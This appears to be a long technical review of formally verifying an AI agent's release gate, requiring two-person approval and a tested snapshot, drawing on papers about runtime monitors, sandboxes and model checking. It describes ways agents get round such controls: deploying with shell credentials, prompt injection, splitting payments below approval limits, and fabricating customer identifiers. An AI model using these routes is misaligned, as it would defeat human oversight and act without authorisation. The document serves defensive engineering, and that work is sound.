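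*Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli, 2026) checks a workflow's design before anyone builds it. The designer assembles the workflow from blocks such as "observe", "assess", "plan" and "enforce", each with declared inputs and outputs. A program then checks the connections between blocks against 12 fixed rules, without using temporal logic. One rule requires strong actions, such as bans, to pass through a decision or policy gate.

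Flandre and colleagues started from three correct workflows, for moderating social media accounts, controlling the quality of Wikipedia edits and settling edit wars. From these they derived 48 test workflows. Half were correct, and half contained one to three planted errors each, 41 in total. Their program found all the errors and raised no false alarms. It did equally well on 168 versions that kept the logic but rearranged the graph. They describe this as a test of whether the program implements the rules correctly. It can show little more than that, because they created the faulty workflows by breaking those same rules.

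The gate can be an agent instead of a person, and in the edit-war example it is a safety agent. Another rule allows an enforcing block only one source of control, so a designer who connected two reviewers directly to the deployment block would presumably break that rule. The designer would have to combine the approvals inside a single gate, and the rules do not cover how that gate counts them.

One of the 12 rules resembles rollback readiness. It requires that a user can still reach the appeal process after a punishment, so a ban that stops the user from writing on any page, including the appeals page, violates it. But Flandre and colleagues point out that the rules do not establish whether a tool call is reversible or authorised.

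### Judging recorded runs

AgentVerify, the source of two approval rules discussed earlier, has 23 LTL templates for an agent's memory, tool calls, external skills and interactions with people. It formally defines verification as covering every possible run of an agent, but its evaluation covers recorded runs.

The evaluation used an agent with 15 tools, based on GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The agent worked through 15 scenarios, each containing a violation, three times with different randomness settings. Small additions to the orchestration layer recorded the agent's events, and a program translated them into a model with about 120 states. The program then combined each recording with an automaton for the negated formula, as NuSMV does with a model.

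A recorded run, like a test, covers only one trace. If an agent skips an approval in one run out of a thousand, three recordings have about a 0.3% chance of including a skip. NuSMV would find the skip, however rare, if the model allows it.

| Method | Reported accuracy | Violations found, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentVerify, on complete recordings | 86.67% | 13 |
| Conditions tested before and after each action | 80.00% | 12 |
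| Twenty hand-written rules, applied during the run | 46.67% | 7 |
| A classifier trained on 200 recordings | 13.33% | 2 on average |
| AgentVerify's own monitor, applied during the run | 6.67% | 1 |

The last column comes from the reported rates of missed violations. Accuracy was supposed to combine missed violations with false alarms, but in every row it equals 100% minus the share missed, so it seems to measure only the share of violations each method found. AgentVerify's analysis of complete recordings also raised false alarms on about 8% of the safe runs.

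Linear temporal logic (LTL) outperformed the simple before-and-after conditions because of a single scenario, and the evaluation's statistical test found no significant difference. The monitor, which was meant to catch violations as they happened, missed all six that the annotators had labelled catastrophic. Its deadlines covered too few steps to catch violations that developed slowly. These results support analysing whole sequences of events, but they are weak evidence that LTL does so better than simpler methods.

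One of the scenarios also shows that a rule can catch a fault without testing for it. The agent has to delete a temporary file and email a summary, and the planted fault is that it does both without human approval in between. The rule that catches this forbids any email after a deletion, so it would also flag a run in which a person approved the email.

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) also checks workflows as they run. It puts past operators, which the fresh-approval rule needs and Agentproof lacks, into the conditions that determine which branch a workflow takes. It also adds a Lean proof that the monitor evaluates these conditions correctly.

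The conditions refer only to the past that is visible to the participant making the choice. If reviewer A has withdrawn approval but the message has not yet reached the gate, the withdrawal is not in the gate's visible past, so a correct monitor can still let the deployment through. Whether that breaks dual control depends on when the company considers a withdrawal to take effect.

### Language models that write NuSMV models

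Agentproof avoids hand-written models by extracting graphs. Another way to avoid them might be to have a language model write the NuSMV file. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested this at JPMorgan Chase with GPT-4o and GPT-5 in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*.

The tasks came from PlanBench, a set of planning problems. Each task described a starting situation, the available actions, a goal and a proposed plan in ordinary language, and the question was whether the plan was valid. A language model turned the facts into yes-or-no variables, used a variable called `stage` to take the plan's actions in order, and wrote an LTL formula of the form `F goal`. NuSMV then checked whether the plan was valid. For comparison, the same language models also judged the plans without NuSMV.

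| Language model | Method | No verdict | Accuracy when there was a verdict | Accuracy over all plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | through NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o | direct judgement | 0% | 80.37% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | through NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5 | direct judgement | 0% | 99.59% | 99.6% |

The "no verdict" cases are mostly files with syntax errors, and Ramani and colleagues left them out of their scores. The last column counts them as wrong. With either scoring method, both language models scored higher without NuSMV than with it, and took a third to a half as long.

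Ramani and colleagues argue that formal checking offers guarantees that a language model's opinion does not. Those guarantees apply to the intended plan only if the file describes it correctly. The team found several cases in which a formal model written by GPT-5 passed the check without fully capturing what the plan was meant to do. They did not count these cases or sort the errors into types, so syntax failures are the only error type with a measured rate.

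Two features of the encoding could let an invalid plan pass even when the language model follows instructions. `F goal` is true even if the plan reaches the goal and later undoes it. An action whose preconditions fail changes nothing, so a plan with an impossible but unnecessary step can still reach the goal. This rarely mattered in the benchmark, where 99.44% of the plans that passed with GPT-5's files were valid.

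The task was also much easier than modelling a gate, because a fixed plan has only one order of events for NuSMV to replay, whereas a model of the release agent must allow events in any order. Both language models are now more than a year old, and newer ones probably make fewer syntax errors. Syntax errors are easier to catch than missing withdrawals, because NuSMV reports them at once but runs a file that omits withdrawals without warning.

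### Exhaustive checks of agent protocols

*RECEIPT* (2026) describes the published check most similar to the release agent's, though it covers neither two-person approval nor rollback readiness. It examines a protocol for an agent that exchanges messages with a running program. The program may exit between any two steps, just as the release agent's snapshot may expire between clearance and deployment.

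A finite-state explorer and TLC, the model checker for TLA+, each checked every possible order of the modelled steps. Five of the seven properties failed without the protocol's rules, and all seven held with them. The two checkers agreed on every version they tried, and both produced a shortest counterexample when the researchers removed a rule.

The checkers also confirmed that the agent could still reply to a live program, interrupt it and issue a new command, so the rules did not pass merely by blocking everything. In later tests on real processes, without a language model, removing a rule from the software led to the forbidden order of events in four of the seven cases, and restoring the rule prevented it. In at least those four cases, the fault was not just a product of the formal model.

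Soni also checked an agent system exhaustively, using the 273-state model described earlier, which includes the permission tokens that tool calls require. Both projects show that exhaustive checking works on the software around a language model. Neither includes a rule requiring two approvers or a usable snapshot.

### Formulas and designs that await a check

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines 30 temporal logic properties for systems in which agents pass tasks to one another. Sixteen concern the host agent, which takes the user's request and divides it up, and the other 14 concern the lifecycle of a single task. The properties cover tool calls through MCP and delegation through Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents.

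The first property, written `AG (request -> AF response)` in NuSMV, means that every request eventually gets a response. Like the request rule for rollbacks, it usually needs a fairness assumption. A precedence rule in another example forbids the agent that moves money from investing before a planning agent has calculated the risk.

Allegrini and colleagues specified these properties but did not check them against a system. They leave deriving models from code and searching for violations to future work. Their list of dangers is still useful for modelling dual control. For example, an agent without access to a sensitive tool can ask an agent with access to do the job. A gate that checks only the caller's identity would accept the second agent as authorised, so the model has to record who started the request.

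*GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) describes a system that runs workflows from diagrams. Each reusable workflow is supposed to come with a statement of what it requires and what it ensures, and a proof checker must accept the corresponding proofs before the workflow enters a shared library. The agent then mostly selects an approved workflow and fills in the details instead of inventing a sequence of tool calls.

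The proof checking has been specified but is still being developed. A pilot in three clinics during 2025 ran 8,728 workflows, of which 97.08% completed, but it used an early prototype without any of the proofs. A workflow counted as completed if one call creating an order in the patient-record system succeeded. The completion rate was 98.96% in the clinic that took part all year and 88.90% in one that belonged to a larger organisation, where some staff lacked permission to place orders in certain departments. The pilot is evidence about connecting to hospital software, but Morris and colleagues say it is not evidence for the verification layer.

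The finished system would leave part of dual control unproven. Its design treats human decisions as assumptions, so the software records them but proves nothing about them. Only diagrams without loops are eligible for proof, so a change that returns to reviewer A after a withdrawal would have to run in the part of the system without proofs.

### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues systematically reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for agents' plans. Their survey includes Agentproof, AgentVerify and the JPMorgan study, but none of the other work described in this section so far. They searched six databases in May 2026 and found 71 separate records, of which the reviewer read 47 in full.

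Only four of the 38 studies fall under model checking. Two are AgentVerify and the JPMorgan study, and a third checks how language models divide work among robots. The fourth presents VeriPlan, a planning tool. Twelve people tried it, and model checking improved their plans and their satisfaction. Dantas and colleagues list AgentVerify as a check made before execution, although its best result came from recordings of finished runs. They also rate it as one of 12 studies with a high risk of bias.

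Dantas and colleagues graded nine main claims from the literature with GRADE, a system from medicine for rating how reliable a reported figure is. Seven received the lowest grade, "very low", which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. One of these, that searching workflow graphs finds structural defects in under a second, rests on a single study of 18 workflows. The other two claims were graded "moderate", but they concern agents' scores on a safety benchmark and the syntax of LTL written by language models, not checking workflows. Even these grades are generous, because GRADE normally starts observational evidence at "low", while Dantas and colleagues started every claim at "high" because they consider benchmarks closer to controlled studies.

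The low grade is a good reason to distrust the reported rates, because 18 invented examples can't show how many companies' workflows lack a human gate. It isn't a reason to distrust a counterexample. A correct search settles whether a particular graph contains a path around its human node, and a second laboratory would get the same answer. The remaining doubt is whether the graph matches the software.

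One person did the original screening for the review. In September, three of its authors independently screened 37 records from a repeated search and agreed on 32. All three would have included 11 studies missing from the review, ten of which were already available in May, and would have left out three that were in it.

Dantas and colleagues report that no study in the review demonstrates model checking on realistic long tasks, such as software work with hundreds of actions. Existing systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. This is a serious limit for verifying an agent's whole plan. It matters less for a gate, because the gate's model does not grow when the agent takes more steps. The model for the release agent has the same 24 states however many times the agent asks to deploy.

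### Approval and rollback in one workflow

The human check in Agentproof, the approval rules in AgentVerify and the gate rule in the building-block checker can all be satisfied by a single approver. None requires approvals from two different people that are both still in force.

Rollback gets even less attention. One AgentVerify template is supposed to ensure that the agent either commits a database write or rolls it back, but its formula, `G (write -> F commit)`, includes only the commit. A run that makes one bad write and correctly rolls it back would violate the formula.

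Nobody has published a check of both rules, but difficulty is probably not the reason. The release agent's model fits in 22 lines, including the rule. A real gate would need a larger model, but probably still one far smaller than the industrial models NuSMV already handles. A company might also have checked its own gate and seen no reason to publish the result.

The closest published design is *Guarded Commits* (2026), which makes human approval part of the workflow's transaction. It is meant for actions that "local rollback cannot cleanly undo". In its main example, an agent has written a code change and wants to merge it into the shared code. A blocking step called a barrier holds the workflow until a person has reviewed the evidence. In many current systems, approval happens in a separate tool that the orchestration layer does not control, so an action can more easily run without a matching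 approval.

In this design, only a component that validates the commit may hold the merge credential, because an agent with the credential could call the merge service directly and bypass the barrier.

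## What a passing check proves about a deployed agent

When NuSMV reports that a rule holds, it has established a fact about a finite model. The company wants to know that its deployed agent never acts without two approvals and a way back. Getting from one to the other takes five premises:

1. Every real deployment goes through the gate that the engineer modelled.
2. The running system does only what the model allows.
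3. Whenever the model's approval and snapshot variables are true, two authorised people really have approved this change and production really can be restored.
4. The formula states the company's requirement.
5. The model checker is correct.

Every deployment in the real system goes through the gate (premise 1), and the events leading up to it match a trace of the model (premise 2). That trace satisfies the formula (premise 5), which means that both approval variables and the snapshot variable are true at the moment of deployment (premise 4). Two people have therefore approved the change, and it can be rolled back (premise 3). The argument is valid, so its conclusion can be false only if a premise is false.

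If someone is 95% sure of each of the five premises, the chance that all five hold could be as low as 75%, because the five 5% doubts can add up to 25%. If the premises are independent, the chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

### Routes around the gate

An agent that can deploy from the command line can bypass the gate. According to *Guarded Commits*, coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor restrict access to files and the network, but they typically give the terminal access to the user's credentials, which may include the right to deploy. Amazon blamed overly broad permissions of this kind for the AWS outage of December 2025.

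This can happen even if the agent isn't at fault. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, and the language model may follow them. Premise 1 therefore can't depend on the language model to avoid an open route.

People also turn checks off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. These are personal settings for everyday coding, and a production gate should be harder to disable. But if an administrator can disable the gate, the NuSMV model must include a transition that does so.

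The simplest remedy, as in *Guarded Commits*, is to store the deployment credential only in the gate. The company can test this by trying to deploy with the agent's own credentials; the attempt should fail.

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, control the agent's whole environment instead. Their system runs the agent in a small virtual machine. The agent's file changes go to a temporary copy, and its network requests pass through a proxy that can read them and hold them back. The monitor at this boundary sees the same file and network operations whether they come from a tool call, a shell command or a script that the agent has just written. It provides three guarantees, even if an attacker fully controls the agent:

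- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

The first guarantee is close to premise 1. It assumes the monitored channels are the only ways out and the host and monitor work correctly. It also assumes the language model provider does not cooperate with the attacker, because the monitor does not check the connection to that provider. Hempel and colleagues do not cover escapes from the virtual machine.

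Kairos does not guarantee that the monitor releases only the right effects. A written policy settles the clear cases, and a language model or a person decides the others. The monitor can delay those decisions. Suppose the agent follows a web guide and installs a script that runs at every commit. Kairos writes the script to the temporary copy and lets the agent continue. When the script runs and tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks the request, and the attempt is good evidence for discarding the script.

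On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. With Kairos, the agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 82.7% without it. A strict version that refused every unclear effect completed 42.7% of harmless tasks and was no more secure, within the variation between runs. Monitoring added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request.

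To enforce dual control, the company would have to replace the language model's decision with the gate's fixed conditions, because a 2.7% failure rate is too high for a rule that should have no exceptions. The gate would also have to recognise a deployment from the network request alone, because no tool call named "deploy" reaches this monitor.

### Keeping the software in step with the model

A safety result carries over to the real system if the model over-approximates that system, but someone still has to show that it does. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) narrows the gap between model and system by running the model as the gate.

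Their model is a Petri net, a diagram in which "places" hold marks and "transitions" consume and produce them. An approval puts a mark in a place and a deployment removes it. If the place starts with M₀ marks, the number left is:

M = M₀ + approvals − deployments

A place can't hold fewer than zero marks, so if M₀ is zero, deployments can never outnumber approvals. This holds for any number of approvals, and proving it doesn't require searching through states. A mark can also carry a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the approved version, so that the agent can't use the approval for an edited version.

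A tool call goes ahead only if it corresponds to a transition, a validator accepts its arguments, the necessary marks are present and a supervisor permits it. The supervisor is a table, computed in advance, that excludes any step from which events outside the gate's control could lead to a forbidden state. Gu and Zhu prove that if the net is safe, the running system is safe too, under four assumptions. They also give cases that show why none of the assumptions can be dropped:

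| Assumption | Case that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The net's starting state matches the real system | The net starts with an approval that nobody gave |
| Every real step matches the step that the net records | The software records the deletion of the production database as the deletion of a test copy |
| Every state that the net allows is really safe | The forbidden states do not include a credential leak |
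| Every consequential action and every outside event goes through the harness | The agent deploys from a shell, or nobody reports an incident that has frozen releases |

The shell case violates premise 1, the wrongly recorded deletion and the unreported incident violate premise 2, and the approval that nobody gave violates premise 3. The credential leak is a specification mistake, which falls under premise 4. Running the model as the gate makes premise 2 easier to defend, but the premise is still needed because the gate relies on the code that translates tool calls into transitions, which Gu and Zhu consider the part most prone to error.

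The second assumption also requires an action to take effect at the moment the net records it, but a real rollout takes longer. In Gu and Zhu's example of a release agent, an incident can freeze releases after a rollout has started. If the infrastructure then finishes the rollout by itself, no gate can both allow deployments and guarantee that nothing goes live during a freeze. Splitting the rollout into preparation and publication solves this, because the gate can then block publication. The repaired net has 32 reachable states, and the supervisor keeps the system out of the two forbidden ones. The 24-state NuSMV model treats deployment as a single step, so it could not have exposed this problem and can't represent a reviewer who withdraws approval halfway through a rollout.

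Gu and Zhu tested the harness with a script in place of a language model. In up to half of the script's proposals, an injected instruction made it request immediate deployment. Across 10,000 runs per setting, the harness allowed no unauthorised deployments, and every run completed its task. With a simulated filter for malicious requests instead, about 15% of runs ended in an unauthorised deployment even without any injection, because the script sometimes requested deployment too early by mistake and the filter blocked only malicious requests. The test shows what the harness does once an agent misbehaves, but not how a real language model reacts to refusals. The example also needs only one reviewer and has no rollback after publication, so a company would have to add its own rules for two-person approval and rollback readiness.

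*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that intervenes while the language model is still writing a tool call. A developer writes rules such as "before reading an order, the agent must have identified the customer, and that customer must own the order". Agent-C records earlier calls and their results, and uses a solver to check whether the new call would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C makes the language model try again until it produces a permitted call or reaches a retry limit.

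Kamath and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline:

| Language model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with it | Tasks completed within policy without it | Tasks completed within policy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Agent-C's design should produce perfect conformance, since it checks every call against the same rules that define conformance. The increase in completed tasks is more informative, because it shows that the rules did not hinder the agent's work. Agent-C supports premise 2 for tool calls that pass through it, but it assumes premise 1. Hempel and colleagues point out that defences at this level can't detect what a script does once the agent runs it.

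A gate that matches its model today may stop matching it after the next edit. *Guarded Commits* fixes the plan and the policy version before it evaluates an action. The runtime, not the language model, records the workflow's path, and the component holding the credential compares that path with the approved plan. A company could protect a NuSMV result in a similar way by storing the result with a digest of the gate's code and settings. If the digest no longer matched when the gate started, the gate would refuse all deployments until somebody repeated the check.

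### The verifier tax

Enforcing a safety rule doesn't ensure that the agent gets its work done. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this on τ-bench with two fairly small language models. In one version, the agent acted directly. In the other two, a verifier checked each action first and could send it back for revision. The verifier was the same language model with different instructions, either general advice or the domain's written policy.

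In one setting, the verifier blocked 94.1% of the actions that broke the policy. The share of tasks that agents completed both correctly and without a violation was nevertheless below 5% in most settings:

| Language model | Tasks | No verifier | Verifier with general advice | Verifier with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | shop | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
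| GLM-4-9B | airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | shop | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

These rates were just as low without the verifier, so it did not cause them. Using the verifier took 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens per task.

The main problem was that the agents made up information. In one shop task, a customer was reluctant to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted this as identification. Fabrications like this accounted for over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in the shop. A fixed rule could have required every identifier to come from an earlier tool result, as Sah and colleagues recommend.

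The 94.1% figure is doubtful. It comes from GPT-OSS-20B's shop tasks, but elsewhere the paper appears to count only three safety rejections on those tasks. Dantas and colleagues also give the finding their lowest certainty grade because nobody has replicated it. Agent-C improved both safety and completion on the same benchmark, using stronger models and a solver instead of a language model as the verifier. The verifier tax is therefore better evidence against small language models as verifiers than against gates with fixed conditions.

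The gate can still end up refusing an agent many times. If the agent reaches a state where it asks for a forbidden action with probability b at every attempt, the gate will refuse it b/(1 − b) times on average before the agent does something else, which is 99 times for b = 0.99. Gu and Zhu use this to prove that a gate that refuses as little as possible at each step can cause far more refusals overall than a stricter gate that keeps the agent out of such states.

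An error message that explains why an action was blocked can also make an agent less likely to try it again. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this by blocking actions that had become unsafe. Agents retried in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the data had a new version number and given a possibly outdated copy of it, but in 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and its current value. The release agent's gate should therefore return "reviewer A's approval is missing", not just "refused".

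### Approvals given without a close look

NuSMV treats an approval as a yes-or-no variable. It has no information about whether the reviewer read anything.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the organisers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

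If two reviewers decide independently and each has a 13.6% chance of rejecting the command, both would approve it 74.6% of the time (0.864²), so at least one would stop it in about a quarter of cases. If each has a 5% chance, at least one would stop it in fewer than one case in ten.

The problem is probably smaller for production releases than these numbers suggest. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, while a release reviewer sees fewer requests and is responsible for the result. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that people review larger decisions more carefully. Anthropic was also promoting its own product, an automated classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

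*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, so awareness of the danger does not seem to be enough to make people review actions closely. The sample was not representative, but the comparison matters for two-person approval because a company can't infer from good code review that the same people also examine the commands an agent wants to run.

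Sometimes the problem is the approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analyses. In 80, people had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not tell them enough. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could do anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. Seeing that the latest snapshot is three days old, for instance, would give a reviewer a reason to refuse.

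A company can also measure how often its reviewers catch bad changes by occasionally submitting a deliberately bad one to a safe copy of the release process. Without that measurement, the gate's records can show at most that two people approved a change, not whether they reviewed it properly.

### Approvals that no longer apply

Even a careful approval can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Zheng and colleagues tested this with sixteen operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as granting someone a role. In their main test, another program changed the data between the gate's check and the action.

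| Method | Unsafe actions, of all attempts | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% |
| Check first, act afterwards | 45.5% | 0% |
| Require an unchanged version number | 0% | 80% |
| Test the conditions in the same database statement as the action | 0% | 0% |

Checking separately in advance was no better than not checking, because the change always came after the check. When the changes came at random times, the same method allowed at most 0.2% unsafe actions. An ordinary test could therefore easily miss the fault, but an attacker who can choose when to make the change could exploit it. The last method corresponds to the repaired gate that checks and deploys in one step.

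That method covers only the conditions that somebody has written down. Five dangers outside those conditions got through every time. In one, the agent granted a role after the approval had expired, because the rule tested whether an approval existed but not its expiry date. The method also needs all the facts in one place. When the authorisation was in a separate service, 9.1% of attempts were unsafe because someone revoked it between the check and the action. Approvals are often kept in a separate system, such as a code-review site, so the release agent's gate would have this problem unless the two systems coordinate.

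*Guarded Commits* makes the component that holds the credential test four conditions immediately before the action:

- The workflow really passed through the required approval step.
- The reviewer decided under the policy version and the record of earlier decisions that this transaction started with.
- The digest of the change matches the one that the reviewer approved.
- If the system reuses an earlier decision, the situation is equivalent and the reviewer's credentials still meet the requirement.

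The design allows only one decision-maker per gate and leaves approval by several people out of scope. For two-person approval, a company would have to add a second approval step and ensure that a different person completes it. The evidence comes from reconstructing records for 271,035 past decisions and edits in public data, so it shows that the design is feasible, but not that it prevents bad releases.

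*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) uses digital signatures to tie evidence to a single request. The agent declares its intended action and receives a random identifier. It then collects signed statements from the services that run tests, manage code review and scan for vulnerabilities. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time under the signature, so the agent can't alter it or use it for another request. A central hub verifies the signatures and applies a fixed policy. In the deployment example, the policy requires at least two approvals, successful tests and no serious vulnerabilities.

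A signature proves who made a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. In this example, the code-review service signs the number of approvals, so anyone who steals the service's key can report two approvals that nobody gave. Having each reviewer sign with a separate key would be safer. The expiry time shortens the gap between check and use but doesn't close it. If a reviewer withdraws approval one minute after the service signs, the withdrawal may have no effect until the attestation expires, so Salfeld-Nebgen suggests checking for revocation just before the action. The policy has no condition for a snapshot, but a backup service could attest to one in the same format.

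### Effects that nobody approved

Two approvals, even if careful and current, cover only what the reviewers saw. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent splits a large payment into pieces small enough to need no approval. The attack always succeeded when the policy had no limit on the total and never succeeded when it had one. The company that requires a second approval above $10,000 therefore has to apply that rule to the sum of related payments as well as to each payment.

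A single approved action can have hidden effects too. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. The database has a trigger, code that runs automatically after an update, which also creates a notification that nobody approved. The agent requested the right change and the database reported success, so a gate that examines only the request would not detect the notification.

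The EffectMatch system compares the approved effects with the actual ones. The application first lists the changes that the action is allowed to make. EffectMatch then runs the command in a database transaction without committing it, collects all the changes, and compares the two lists. If they match, it commits the transaction. In the invoice example they differ, so it rolls back both the payment status change and the notification. If it can't tell whether it has seen every change, it marks the result as indeterminate and blocks dependent steps.

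In a test with 12 business tasks, Zhang and colleagues derived the approved effects from the request and the initial data before the agent ran. EffectMatch accepted all the correct executions and rejected all 39 combinations of a task and a planted fault, each repeated three times. They also report that it prevented every incorrect change they tried in a larger set of 206 tasks.

The results support the comparison itself, but they don't show that the list of approved effects is complete. If the agent writes that list, the check relies on the agent's own claim about what was approved. The method is also weaker outside the database. Once a payment request has gone to a bank, EffectMatch can't hold it back for inspection, and can only stop later steps from treating an uncertain payment as a success.

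Hidden effects matter for rollback as well as approval. If the trigger writes to a second database that the snapshot does not include, restoring the snapshot leaves the two databases inconsistent. Comparing the actual effects with the contents of the snapshot would reveal the omission before anyone needs to roll back.

### Snapshots that nobody has restored

The snapshot variable becomes true when the backup job reports success, even if the copy is unusable. A backup job can also fail without anybody noticing. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a code-hosting company, accidentally deleted data from the production database. The regular backups had been failing because the backup program's version did not match the database's, and the warning emails had not arrived. GitLab recovered from a copy about six hours old that an engineer had made for another purpose.

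In a restore drill, the company tests the snapshot by loading it into a separate environment, starting the old version of the software and comparing the data with known totals. It also records how long everything takes. The people on call should run the drill with the credentials they would have in an emergency, because the snapshot is useless if none of them can open it.

In the model, the gate can test a variable `restorable` instead of `s`, which is true while an unexpired snapshot exists. `restorable` becomes true only after a drill on that snapshot succeeds. It becomes false when the snapshot expires or when the agent changes something the drill depended on, such as the database format. This makes the rule stricter but adds a delay before each deployment. If loading the database takes four hours, the newest snapshot that the gate accepts is always at least four hours old.

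Many companies would find that too slow and test only some snapshots, so their evidence would be statistical. Suppose 30 drills in a row succeed. If the drills are independent and resemble a real emergency, a failure rate of 9.5% would still produce such a run 5% of the time, because 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. Thirty successes therefore rule out a failure rate above about 10% with 95% confidence, but they do not prove that a failure will never happen. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 successes in a row.

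A drill in a separate environment also does not test effects outside it, such as emails and payments, or whether other systems will accept the old data format.

### The formula and the checker

Premise 4 fails if the engineer writes the wrong formula, which both people and language models often do. It can also fail when the formula is what the engineer intended, because "a way back" suggests that rollback is still possible in the days after a deployment, which the snapshot rule does not cover. The company has to either check the retention rule as well or make a weaker claim. The best evidence for premise 4 is a record of how the people responsible for the rule judged example traces, as in the method of Prasad and colleagues.

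Premise 5 is the easiest to support. If NuSMV reports a violation that isn't real, anyone can find the error by following the counterexample through the model. A pass comes with no counterexample, but the result for a model this small can be checked independently. The gate that checks again at deployment passes the inductive test, so a short script can confirm the result by trying each of the four possible events in all 24 combinations of values, 96 steps in total. A larger model needs a second model checker, preferably one that shares no code with NuSMV. Misuse, such as mistaking an inconclusive bounded search for a proof, is more likely than a bug in NuSMV.

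### An assurance statement

The company can say "never" only about the part of the claim that the gate controls. NuSMV can prove that the modelled gate never deploys without the right records, and this result applies to the real system as long as premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 hold. Premise 3 concerns people and backups, so the company can support it only with measured rates. Combining those rates with the NuSMV result in one sentence would make the rates look like proof.

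Suppose that the company has extended the release model with names, versions and restore drills, and has checked the result completely. It could then state:

Release gate 4.1 deploys a change only if its records show current approvals of exactly that version by two different authorised people, neither of whom requested it, and an unexpired snapshot that has passed a restore drill. NuSMV checked this for every order of events in the attached model. This result assumes that only the gate can use the deployment credential, that the gate tests its conditions and deploys without a gap in which they could change, that each approver's account belongs to one person, and that the model includes everything the gate and its surroundings can do. The attached tests support these assumptions but do not prove them. The check does not show that the approvers understood the change or that the next restoration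 will succeed, but the attached figures show how often reviewers stopped deliberately bad changes and how often restore drills succeeded. It also does not cover emails, payments or other effects outside the production database. If anyone changes the gate, its settings, the agent's permissions or the backup system, the result no longer applies until a new check passes.
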